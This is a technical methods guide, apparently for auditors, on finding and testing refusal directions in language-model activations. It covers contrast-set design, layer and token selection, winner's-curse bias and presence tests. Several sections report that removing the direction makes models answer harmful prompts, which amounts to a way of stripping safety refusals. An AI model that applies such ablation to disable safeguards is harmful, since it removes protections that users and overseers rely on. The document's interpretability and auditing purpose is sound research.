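When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal hardly changed. An auditor who sorted prompts by harm label could therefore find a clear direction in such a model even though it had largely stopped refusing. Sorting prompts by whether the model refuses them would expose the problem immediately, because the refused group would be nearly empty.

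If the direction turns out to track harm, the causal claim can still be true, since a harm signal that triggers refusals is a cause of refusals. But the auditor can't then claim that the direction represents the model's decision to refuse.

### Matched prompts

One way to keep topic and wording out of the direction is to pair each refused prompt with a near-identical one that the model answers. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* for both safety-based refusals, where the model declines because answering would be wrong, and knowledge-based refusals, where it declines because it cannot know the answer.

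They use sets of four prompts built on one template. In one set, the template asks how to find a phone number. The knowledge version asks for the number of a character in a novel, and its control asks for the Library of Congress's number. The safety version asks for the number of a named person in the user's apartment building, and its control asks for the building management office's number.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 600 pairs of knowledge and safety prompts across 20 subject categories. Fixed rules removed pairs that were nearly identical or had an unclear reason for refusal, leaving 475. GPT-5 rejected 91 of these, leaving 384. The researchers then had a control written for each prompt with as few changes as possible, and required each prompt and its control to share at least half of their combined vocabulary. After automated checks, 269 quadruples remained, each containing two refusal prompts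 and their controls. The researchers ran every prompt on three open chat models and a retrained version of each, and kept the 213 quadruples for which all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls.

That last filter guarantees that the labels match behaviour, but it also favours clear-cut cases, so the results may not apply to borderline requests. An auditor testing one model would discard fewer prompts, because only that model would have to behave as labelled.

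Son and colleagues subtracted each control from its partner and averaged the differences, which gave one direction for knowledge-based refusal and one for safety-based refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models. In a newer model, it was 0.78 with the original set of examples and 0.76 with a second set of 125 matched examples derived from XSTest.

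They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each unit vector lies along the midpoint between the two directions. That sounds like stronger evidence of a shared mechanism, but it is the same result in another form. For two unit vectors with cosine $c$, the projection of each onto their midpoint is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

which gives 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70 and 0.95 for 0.79.

Matching does not remove every confound. The instructions for writing controls favoured public institutions and official contacts for both kinds of refusal, so in the phone number example, both contrasts replace an individual with an institution. Some of the alignment between the two directions could come from that shared change, so an auditor who builds matched pairs should vary the type of edit.

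The behavioural evidence is more limited than the geometric evidence. Son and colleagues tested only the retrained models, adding their directions to activations on the control prompts and counting refusals by phrase matching. Refusals rose strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and weakly in Gemma. The researchers only added these directions, so their results don't show whether refusal depends on them in any of the models.

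However, Petrov (2026) found in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* that unmatched prompts gave a working direction in a 2-billion-parameter model with a hybrid architecture, but topic-matched prompts did not. The test used ten harmful prompts and a more elaborate extraction method than the difference in means.

Petrov attributes the failure to length. Matching cancels the topic, which leaves a difference vector about a tenth as long, and he argues that this is too short to have an effect. For the removal test in this check, that can't be the reason. That test uses only the unit vector, which is the same for $r$ and $r/10$:

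$$\frac{r/10}{\lVert r/10 \rVert} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert} = \hat{r}$$

Length matters in the addition test if the auditor adds the raw difference in means, as Arditi and colleagues did, because a shorter vector changes the activations less. Noise can also distort the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. Suppose random variation among the prompts adds an error of length 1 at right angles to the true difference. If the true difference has length 10, the estimate has a cosine of 0.995 with it. If the true difference has length 1, the cosine drops to 0.71. Such noise could explain a failure with matched prompts, and the auditor can check for it by splitting the contrast set in half at random, computing a direction from each half and comparing the two. If the two directions disagree, a failed test is better evidence of a problem with the prompts than of anything about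 the model.

For now the unmatched design has the stronger record, since removing and adding the direction it produced both worked in 13 models. Matched prompts may be more useful for testing the direction on held-out examples than for deriving it. If a direction derived from unmatched prompts also separates refused prompts from answered ones on the same topic, it can't be measuring topic.

### Categories and datasets

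Models refuse for many reasons, and the direction depends on which of these reasons the contrast set includes. *There Is More to Refusal* computed directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT for 11 sets of prompts. Seven sets concern safety or content policy. The other four cover requests that treat the model as a person, requests with missing information, questions with no determinate answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The researchers call cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between directions typical, but only 18 of the 55 pairs in their full table fall in that range, with 26 above it and 11 below. The similarities ranged from −0.06, between the XSTest set and requests with missing information, to 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes.

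A cosine near 0.5 is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it looks, because ten of the 11 sets drew on one pool of answered prompts. Subtracting the same average from two groups of refused prompts could produce a cosine of 0.5 even if the groups had nothing special in common. This happens when the three averages are equally far apart, since they then form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine of its 60-degree angles is 0.5.

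The source datasets also seem to affect the direction. The four non-safety sets all take their refused prompts from CoCoNot and their answered prompts from WildGuardMix. Averaging the published cosines between those four sets and each safety-related set gives the following values:

| Safety-related set | Refused prompts from | Answered prompts from | Average cosine with the four non-safety sets |
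|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |
| General safety | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| Inappropriate topics | SORRY-Bench | WildGuardMix | 0.43 |
| Help with crimes | SORRY-Bench | WildGuardMix | 0.47 |
| Hate speech | SORRY-Bench | WildGuardMix | 0.47 |
| Unqualified advice | SORRY-Bench | WildGuardMix | 0.56 |
| Safety concerns | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |

The two sets that take both groups from one dataset have the lowest averages, and the set with exactly the same two sources as the non-safety sets has the highest. We would expect this pattern if each direction includes the difference in style between its two datasets. But the sets also differ in content, and the researchers report that their clusters of similar directions do not follow dataset boundaries, so the pattern isn't proof. It is still a good reason to take both groups from the same source where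 possible.

Among safety prompts, the choice of category matters less. The four SORRY-Bench directions had pairwise cosines of 0.73 to 0.92. Zhao and colleagues found that in Qwen2 the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other kinds of harm. The corresponding average for the harmfulness direction was 0.6.

A contrast set made of safety refusals can support a claim about safety refusals in general if it covers several kinds of harm. The claim shouldn't extend to every refusal the model makes, because some non-safety refusals persist after a safety direction is removed. If the deployed model often declines for lack of information or ability, the auditor should limit the claim to safety or build a separate contrast set for those refusals.

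### What to fix and disclose

The language of the prompts also limits the claim. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) made 385 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts from AdvBench and translated them into 18 languages. In all three models they studied, the activations of harmful and harmless prompts were well separated in languages with plenty of training data and less so in languages with little. In Guaraní they overlapped almost completely. Llama 3.1 8B answered about 8% of the harmful prompts in English and four other widely used languages, but more than 70% in the nine languages with the least data. An English contrast set therefore supports a claim only about English, and a set translated into a language with little training data may contain too few refused prompts to define a direction.

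Overlap with training data is harder to rule out. AdvBench has been public since 2023, and many studies of refusal reuse it, including most of those in this section. A developer may have trained the model to refuse its prompts. Alpaca was made to train models, so the answered prompts may have been in the training data too. The direction might then partly reflect recognition of well-known test prompts, and testing on held-out prompts from the same collections wouldn't reveal this. The auditor can ask the developer to search the training data for the prompts and close paraphrases of them, or the auditor can write new prompts and check whether the results hold. If neither is possible, the report should list the overlap as unknown.

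Before computing any direction, the auditor should put these choices in writing:

- the dataset and version behind each group, and whether both groups share a source
- the number of prompts for computing the direction, selecting it and testing it, and the number of random draws
- the share of each refusal category, including non-safety refusals
- the languages, and who or what translated the prompts
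- the rule for dropping prompts on which the model does not behave as labelled
- the method of searching for overlap, both between the sets and with the training data

The report should also state how many prompts the filter removed from each group. Losing 5 of 128 harmful prompts is unremarkable, but losing 60 means the model answers nearly half of the requests it was supposed to refuse, and the direction is based only on the rest.

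New prompts lose their value if the developer can train on them, so the auditor may not want to publish them. The auditor can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A second auditor who later receives the file can use the hash to confirm that the prompts haven't changed since the start of the audit.

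## Choosing the layer and token position

After fixing the contrast set, the auditor has to choose one candidate direction, often from several hundred, before running the main tests. Arditi and colleagues used a simple search for this, and researchers were still using its rules in 2026. The search can select a direction that affects only the wording of refusals. Even if the chosen direction is a good one, its score on the prompts used to select it will usually overstate its effect.

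### The selection algorithm

The search uses the 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts reserved for selection. It computes three scores for each candidate:

- refusal after removal, which is the average log-odds of a refusal opening on the harmful prompts with the candidate removed at every layer and token position
- refusal after addition, which is the same average on the harmless prompts with the candidate added at the layer it came from
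- change on harmless prompts, which is how far removing the candidate shifts the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply

The search keeps a candidate only if its addition score is above 0, its change on harmless prompts is below 0.1, and its layer is in the first 80% of the network. It then selects the remaining candidate whose removal gives the lowest refusal score.

The search includes the condition on addition because the selected direction has to pass both causal tests. Without it, the search could return a direction that is necessary for refusal but cannot trigger it, even if another candidate would pass both tests.

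The change on harmless prompts is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $p_t$ is the normal model's probability for token $t$ and $q_t$ is the probability after removal, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a model can start its reply with only two tokens and gives the first a probability of 90%. If removing the direction lowers that to 80%, the divergence is 0.037. If it lowers it to 72%, the divergence is 0.098, just inside the limit. Swapping the two distributions in the second case gives 0.128, which exceeds the limit, so the audit plan should state their order.

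If removing a direction changes ordinary replies a great deal, the direction probably affects more than refusal, and removing it might stop refusals only by damaging the model. The KL condition excludes such directions, but it covers only the first token of the reply. Removing a candidate that passes can still make the text incoherent 50 tokens later, so the final tests need a label for incoherent responses.

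Arditi and colleagues excluded candidate directions from the last 20% of layers because removing one might change the model's wording without changing its decision to refuse. The model computes token probabilities by comparing its final vector with one direction for each token in its vocabulary. A candidate from the last few layers may lie close to the direction for "I", the first token of "I cannot". Removing it would stop the model from writing "I", but the model might still refuse in other words. The selection score would not detect this because it measures only the probability of the usual refusal openings.

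### How close the choices came to the limits

These are the published results for six of the 13 models. Position −1 is the last post-instruction token, and −2 is the one before it. Layer numbering starts at zero.

| Model | Position | Layer | Refusal after removal | Refusal after addition | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −5 | 12 of 32 | −9.7 | 7.681 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3 70B | −5 | 25 of 80 | −7.8 | 0.126 | 0.021 |
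| Llama 2 13B | −1 | 26 of 40 | −4.4 | 2.794 | 0.092 |
| Gemma 7B | −1 | 14 of 28 | −12.2 | 6.851 | 0.091 |
| Qwen 14B | −1 | 23 of 40 | −5.1 | 1.606 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 72B | −1 | 62 of 80 | −4.2 | 1.885 | 0.034 |

The direction chosen for Llama 3 70B only just met the addition condition. Its score of 0.126 corresponds to a probability of about 53% for a refusal opening, while the score for Llama 3 8B corresponds to more than 99.9%. Each score is an average over 32 prompts. If the scores for individual prompts had a standard deviation of 2, the average would have a standard error of 0.35, and the 70B direction could easily have failed the condition on a different sample of prompts.

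A KL limit of 0.09 instead of 0.1 would have excluded the selected directions for Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B. The direction for Qwen 72B came from layer 62, and the last eligible layer was 63. The other 12 selected directions came from between 26% and 65% of the way through their networks, so it is worth running an extra check that the Qwen 72B direction affects more than the choice of opening words.

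A search for the strongest effect within fixed limits will often select a candidate close to one of those limits, so some near misses are unsurprising. The limits are rules of thumb, so the auditor should repeat the search with slightly tighter and looser ones, still using only the selection prompts, and report whether the choice changes. If a small change in a limit produces a very different direction, the report should describe the result as sensitive to the selection rule.

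Later researchers have mostly kept the limits. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses all three, with a score that compares refusal openings with a list of compliant ones. *From Latents to Wires* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the limits to refusals of adult content in two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash. The search covered every layer outside the last 20%, at nine token positions in Qwen and two in GLM, but only five candidates were eligible in Qwen and three in GLM. The auditor should report the number of eligible candidates, because a search that leaves only three nearly failed to find any.

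The selected direction came from the last post-instruction token in nine of the 13 models, the second-to-last in Gemma 2B, and the fifth-to-last in Yi 6B and both Llama 3 models. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) searches only the last position, on the grounds that refusal is first expressed there. That search would have missed the selected direction in the other four models, though it might have found another that worked nearly as well.

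In Llama 3, the fifth-to-last token is the end-of-turn marker right after the user's request. Given Zhao and colleagues' results, a direction taken from that token could be closer to a harmfulness signal than one taken from the last token. The auditor therefore has more reason to project harmless prompts that the model refuses onto this direction before describing what it represents.

### Selecting by internal similarity

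Arditi's search depends on knowing how a model's refusals begin. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) proposed a search that compares activations without using the model's output text. The idea is that removing a good refusal direction should make the activations for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless ones, and adding it should do the reverse.

COSMIC starts with the same kind of candidates, taken from the last five post-instruction tokens at every layer. It finds the 10% of layers where the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity, and makes all its comparisons there. Let $\bar{b}$ be the average activation for harmful prompts across those layers and $\bar{a}$ the average for harmless prompts. For each candidate, COSMIC computes $\bar{b}_-$, the harmful average after removal, and $\bar{a}_+$, the harmless average after addition.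 The score is

$$\cos(\bar{a}_+, \bar{b}) + \cos(\bar{a}, \bar{b}_-)$$

and the candidate with the highest score wins.

For example, suppose the harmful average is (3, 4) and the harmless average is (0, 4). Removing the candidate (3, 0) from the harmful average gives (0, 4), and adding it to the harmless average gives (3, 4). Both results match their targets with a cosine of 1, so the score is 2, the maximum. Removing the candidate (0, 1) from the harmful average instead gives (3, 0), which has a cosine of 0 with the harmless average. Adding it to the harmless average gives (0, 5), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the harmful average, so the score is 0.8.

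COSMIC keeps Arditi's KL and layer conditions and also discards candidates from the last of its five token positions if they come from later layers than the typical peak in similarity scores for the other four. In Llama 3.1 70B, scores for the first four positions peaked between layers 25 and 35, but scores for the last position rose sharply after that. Siu and colleagues attribute the rise to the last position's closeness to the first output token, where COSMIC measures similarity. They added this condition because intervening at the last position can briefly change late activations without changing the model's behaviour.

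The two searches made these choices in eight chat models:

| Model | Arditi's search | COSMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | position −5, layer 25 | position −5, layer 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | position −5, layer 11 | position −5, layer 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | position −5, layer 12 | position −1, layer 11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | position −3, layer 50 | position −3, layer 49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | position −1, layer 15 | position −1, layer 15 |
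| Gemma 2 27B | none | position −4, layer 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | position −1, layer 23 | position −2, layer 23 |
| Gemma 7B | position −1, layer 14 | position −4, layer 14 |

Wherever both searches found a usable direction, the layers they chose were at most one apart, but they chose the same token position in only four of seven models. This is good evidence that the layer is a property of the model, not an artifact of scoring by refusal phrases. It also suggests that the exact token position often matters less than the layer.

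Siu and colleagues tested the chosen directions on 512 harmful and 512 harmless prompts. Five models from this list have both published figures and a usable direction. When the direction COSMIC selected was removed from these models, Llama Guard 3 marked their responses to roughly 47% to 91% of harmful prompts as unsafe. When it was added, the models refused roughly 69% to 100% of harmless prompts. Siu and colleagues describe COSMIC as generally competitive with the older search and occasionally worse.

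A search can fail without warning, as happened with Gemma 2 27B. Arditi's search found no suitable direction, while COSMIC returned one from layer 0 that had almost no effect. At the start of layer 0, a template token's activation is only its initial embedding, because attention has not yet brought in information about the request. The harmful and harmless averages should therefore differ only by rounding error. Yet the model does seem to have a direction that can cause refusals, since adding a COSMIC candidate from layer 21 with a related method made it refuse 76% of harmless prompts. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no refusal direction. The auditor should also check the length of the winning vector, because a near-zero length would have exposed the layer 0 result.

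COSMIC is most useful when the model's output text doesn't show whether a candidate direction is good. COSMIC tested this with a system prompt that made six models refuse every request with the same sentence, so Arditi's score could not tell good candidates from bad ones. Applying this prompt only during selection left COSMIC's choice of layer and position unchanged in 10 of 12 cases. When the prompt was also applied to the examples used to compute the direction, the models refused the harmless examples as well as the harmful ones. COSMIC's selection method could not compensate for this, and the results were much worse in several models. In Qwen2.5 72B, removing the direction led to unsafe responses on 17% of harmful prompts, down from about 88%.

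Other internal scores don't use interventions. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) ranks layers by how consistent the direction is across two sets of prompts, how well it separates safe from unsafe prompts, and how far safe prompts lie from the boundary. All three concern separation, and a direction can separate prompts without having any causal effect. Interventions are therefore a better basis for selection in this check. COSMIC is most useful as a cross-check or for a model whose refusals have no standard opening.

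### Whether one layer is special

A successful search may not mean that refusal happens at the chosen layer, and an independent 2026 replication on Llama 3.1 8B gives a reason for caution. The researcher computed a direction at each of the model's 32 layers from 297 refused harmful prompts and 297 harmless ones, always at the end-of-turn marker. The researcher then tested the layers one at a time, and the direction from layer 12 turned the most refusals into answers. That is close to the layers that Arditi's search (11) and COSMIC (10) chose for the same model.

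The researcher then compared three kinds of removal on 100 harmful prompts:

| Intervention | Prompts answered | Average refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, removed at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, removed at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, with layer 12 left alone | 98% | −0.96 |

Leaving layer 12 unmodified made no difference, so the model does not need a special step at that layer to refuse. The replication concludes that refusal is spread redundantly across layers and that the direction from layer 12 works unusually well at all of them.

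This is weaker evidence of separate refusal mechanisms than it may appear. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their directions can be very similar. Another replication found close alignment from the middle layers onwards in this model. Removing the directions from layers 11 and 13 may therefore remove most of what layer 12 would have contributed. All three answer rates are also near 100%, so any difference between them would be hard to detect. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the refusal signal is readable at many layers.

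This makes the exact choice of layer less critical for the auditor. If the direction from layer 12 works, those from layers 11 and 13 probably should too, and the audit plan can include them as a check. If both fail, the layer 12 result is suspect. The final report should say that the direction came from layer 12, not that refusal is located there.

### Models that reason before answering

In a reasoning model, the auditor can look for a refusal direction in activations from the template tokens before the chain of thought, from the chain of thought itself, or from the token that closes it. The choice matters because whether the model will refuse may not yet be determined when it starts to reason. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that fixing the chain of thought made the outcome considerably more predictable in all four models it studied.

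Positions inside the chain of thought don't line up across prompts. The 50th token might be part of a restatement of the request in one response and part of a decision to refuse in another. Yamaguchi and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the activations over the whole chain of thought before computing the difference in means. They computed a second direction from the template tokens before it, and chose the best layer for each:

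| Model | Layer, template tokens | Layer, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 19 |

In every model, the best layer was four to eight layers later for the chain of thought, so an auditor who has chosen a layer for one kind of position can't reuse it for another.

Jin and colleagues used a single position, the token that closes the chain of thought, and searched only over layers. This token is the nearest equivalent to the last post-instruction token in an ordinary chat model, because the final answer follows it. In GLM-4.7-Flash, they selected layer 29 with reasoning on and layer 19 with it off. The two settings need separate searches, and the auditor should test both if customers can use both.

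The auditor also has to move the log-odds score to the first token of the final answer, or judge full responses instead. The auditor should specify in the plan whether the model writes a new chain of thought during each intervention. If it continues from one written without the intervention, that text may already contain a decision to refuse, and removing the direction may come too late to change the answer.

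### Why the winner looks better than it is

The candidate that scores highest in the search usually does so partly because it has a strong effect and partly because chance raised its score on the selection prompts. The chance part does not carry over to new prompts, so the measured effect tends to shrink when the auditor tests the candidate again. This selection bias is also known as the winner's curse.

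Suppose removing any one of 100 candidate directions would leave the model refusing exactly half of all harmful prompts. The auditor tests each candidate on 32 prompts. The average candidate leaves 16 refusals, but if the results are independent, the best of the 100 will typically leave about 9 by chance. The auditor would then report a refusal rate of 28% for a direction whose true rate is 50%. On 100 held-out prompts, the same direction would leave about 50 refusals.

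*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected overstatement when candidates also differ in quality:

$$\text{overstatement} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.5 for 100 candidates. In the example, there are no real differences, so $h^2$ is 0, $\sigma$ is 8.8 percentage points from chance alone, and the overstatement is about 22 points. If real differences raised $\sigma$ to 20 points, chance would account for about a fifth of the variance and the overstatement would fall to about 10 points.

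The bias in a real search is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Directions from neighbouring layers give similar results on the same prompts, so 400 candidates provide fewer than 400 independent chances of a high score by luck. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, found that the bias is largest with small samples, noisy measurements and candidates of nearly equal quality. Refusal searches often have small samples and nearly equal candidates. When candidates are nearly equal, though, picking the wrong one does little harm, and the main error is in the reported effect size.

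Researchers have measured the same problem in other work with AI models. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared choosing a layer on test data with choosing it on separate validation data, in models of brain recordings. Using the test data raised the best reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, a middle layer seemed to beat the model's final output only because researchers had chosen it on the test data. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise found a consistent upward bias when evaluators tuned language models on a benchmark and reported the winner's score on that same benchmark.

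Yamaguchi and colleagues chose their layers using a small part of the held-out test set, and drew the 24 prompts for their main comparison from the same test set. Any prompt used for both would bias the results towards the chosen layer. They tried only one candidate per layer for each type of position, which limits this bias, but an auditor should avoid the overlap, as Arditi and colleagues did.

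Statistical corrections for the winner's curse exist, but *Valuing Winners* found that some of them overcorrect. Testing on fresh prompts is simpler and requires no assumptions about how the candidates vary. The auditor should record the chosen layer, position and vector, then leave them unchanged. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) similarly chose layers on training data and froze them for testing. If the direction does badly on the held-out prompts and the auditor tries the runner-up, those prompts have been used for selection, so the runner-up must be tested on a new set. Alternatively, the auditor can use a certificate that accounts for the search, as He and colleagues did in their audits of models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

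## Testing whether the direction is present

The direction is present if projections of held-out prompts onto it separate refused prompts from answered ones better than chance, and if directions computed from independent halves of the contrast set agree. A model can meet both conditions without using the direction to refuse, so a pass only justifies going on to the removal and addition tests. A failure is more informative, because if refused and answered prompts have the same projection onto the direction, it can't explain why the model treats them differently.

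### Measuring separation

The usual measure of separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher projection than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. If there are no ties,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R||A|}\sum_{t \in R}\sum_{s \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{r}\cdot x(t) > \hat{r}\cdot x(s)\right]$$

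where $R$ and $A$ are now the refused and answered held-out prompts, and the bracket counts 1 when the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose three refused prompts have projections of 5, 4 and 2, and three answered prompts have projections of 3, 1 and 0. The refused prompt has the higher projection in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. To see whether chance could produce this result, the auditor shuffles the labels. There are 20 ways to label three of the six prompts "refused", and two of them give an AUROC of 0.89 or more, so random labels would score at least this high 10% of the time. Even a perfect score would occur by chance once in 20. With 50 prompts in each group, there are too many labelings to list, so the auditor tests a random sample of them, and a thousand is enough.

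Shuffling only the held-out labels works because the direction was already fixed. If the auditor instead uses cross-validation, they have to shuffle the labels first and rerun every later step, including computing the directions. When prompts come in matched sets, the auditor should shuffle labels only within each set to preserve differences between topics. Son and colleagues did this with their sets of four, randomly swapping the knowledge and safety labels and recomputing the cosine between the two refusal directions.

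The prompts must be held out because a difference in means separates its own prompts even when the labels mean nothing. If activations vary equally and independently in $D$ dimensions, random labels on $n$ prompts per group push the two averages apart by about $\sqrt{2D/n}$ standard deviations. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, computed AUROC on the same 112 prompts per group that had given them the direction. For 112 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the gap from random labels would be 8.6 standard deviations. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer dimensions, but even 100 would give a gap of 1.3 and an AUROC of about 0.83. (Their removal tests did use held-out prompts.)

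AUROC can't rise above 1, so it can't distinguish good separation from excellent separation. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses $d'$, the gap between the two average projections divided by their pooled standard deviation. In the six-prompt example, $d'$ is 1.5. It has no upper limit, so it is more useful for comparing two versions of a model that both separate the prompts almost perfectly.

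### Agreement between halves

The measure of stability is the cosine $c$ between directions from two random halves of the contrast set, at the chosen layer and position. If the errors in the two halves are independent and of similar size, the direction from the full set has a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2c}{1+c}}$$

with the direction that unlimited prompts from the same sources would give. A split-half cosine of 0.81 implies 0.95 for the full set, and 0.5 implies 0.82. One split can be lucky, so it is better to average over many.

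Shuffling the labels before computing a direction from each half of the data gives the auditor a fairer baseline than random directions do. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions rarely have an absolute cosine above 0.05, so almost any agreement looks impressive by comparison. But activations vary mostly along a few dimensions, so even directions computed from meaningless labels tend to lie along those dimensions and can agree by chance.

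Refusal directions usually pass this test. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) resampled their prompts 64 times in versions of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The cosines stayed above 0.9 except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. Resampled sets share many prompts, so these cosines are probably higher than they would be with independent halves.

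Agreement between the two halves shows that the direction doesn't depend much on which prompts the auditor drew. The comparison can't detect a topic confound, because both halves would share it.

### Why presence is weak evidence

A base model, which is a language model that hasn't yet been trained as a chat assistant, could pass the separation test with a direction that it hardly uses to refuse anything. Base models continue text and mostly don't refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions from four chat models and compared them with activations from each chat model and its base model, on harmful and harmless instructions. In the base models, much as in the chat models, activations had a high cosine similarity with the direction on harmful instructions and a low one on harmless instructions. The researchers concluded that safety training makes use of a representation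 that already exists in the base model.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, seem at first to contradict this. They computed a new direction in the base model of Llama 3.1 8B and found that it had a very low cosine with the direction in the chat model. It also had little effect there:

| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused after removal | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
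|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| A different fine-tuned version of the base model | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The two findings are compatible because a direction can separate two groups well even if it has a low cosine with their difference in means. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by (2, 9) on average in the base model, and the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0). The base model's difference in means has a cosine of only 0.22 with that direction. But the groups are 2 units apart along it, and if prompts within each group vary by only 0.5, the AUROC is nearly 1. Du and colleagues also chose the best layer and position separately for each model, which could have lowered the cosine further.

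The base model opened with a refusal phrase on 21% of harmful prompts. Removing its own refusal direction lowered that only to 17%.

Whether the direction shows up in a model's activations also depends on how the prompts are written. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two formats. On questions that the model usually refused when they were open-ended, its activations had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. With answer options attached, the same questions scored below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts, and the model almost never refused them. The difference was much weaker in Qwen3-8B. An auditor who used multiple-choice questions could wrongly conclude that the direction was absent. Openly harmful prompts scored 0.34, so good separation on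 those doesn't guarantee good separation on technical questions that the model also refuses.

### A validation gate from another behaviour

The best recent example of a presence test is for capitulation, not refusal. A model capitulates when it gives up a correct answer after the user objects. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (November 2026), Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction behind this behaviour in eight chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 568 trivia questions and four kinds of objection, each worded five ways. They published their hypotheses and pass criteria before collecting data.

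For each question on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, they subtracted the average activation for holding firm from the average for giving in, then averaged these differences over questions. To pass their test, a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of its calculation. That score also had to be more than two standard deviations above the mean score from labels shuffled within each question. As a positive control, they ran the same code on an easy distinction, whether the user had objected at all, and it scored 1.000 in every model. This rules out a broken pipeline, but the control is too easy to show that the pipeline would detect a faint signal.

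Three of the eight models passed: Qwen2.5 7B (0.778), Qwen2.5 14B (0.720) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.710). Four of the other five scored significantly higher than they did with shuffled labels, but below 0.70, so seven of the eight would have counted as having the direction if statistical significance were the only criterion.

The researchers then removed the direction from two models that had passed and, as a negative control, from one that had failed:

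| Model | AUROC | Gate | Correct answers reversed, normal model | Change after removal, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | passed | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Aamir and Bin Adil have only thin evidence for their conclusion that the margin by which a direction passes the presence test predicts whether removing it changes behaviour. The interval for the failed direction includes −4.8, so its true effect could be as large as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. The Llama result is stronger, since its interval excludes an effect of that size. It is also the more useful warning for an auditor, because the direction passed a careful presence test and removing it had no detectable effect. A fourth test, on Qwen2.5 14B, would have helped, but the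 researchers postponed it because of cost.

They also describe five measurement hazards, all of which have a counterpart in a refusal check:

| Hazard | What happened in the capitulation study | What to do in a refusal check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed 10% to 12% of the labels | Test at the precision the deployed model uses |
| Merging two outcomes | Counting "gave no answer" as "gave a wrong answer" reversed one comparison | Keep partial refusals and incoherent text separate |
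| Wording of the prompts | Some paraphrases made models dispute the objection instead of reconsidering | Read a sample of responses to every kind of prompt |
| Intervention software | In Llama 3.1 8B, 13% of responses fell into repetitive loops, against under 1% with ordinary software | Run the normal and altered models in the same software, and compare the normal one with the deployed service |
| Thresholds based on standard deviations | One attention head scored 0.840 and beat the best scores from shuffled labels, but failed a threshold of 0.924 | Use percentiles of the shuffled scores |

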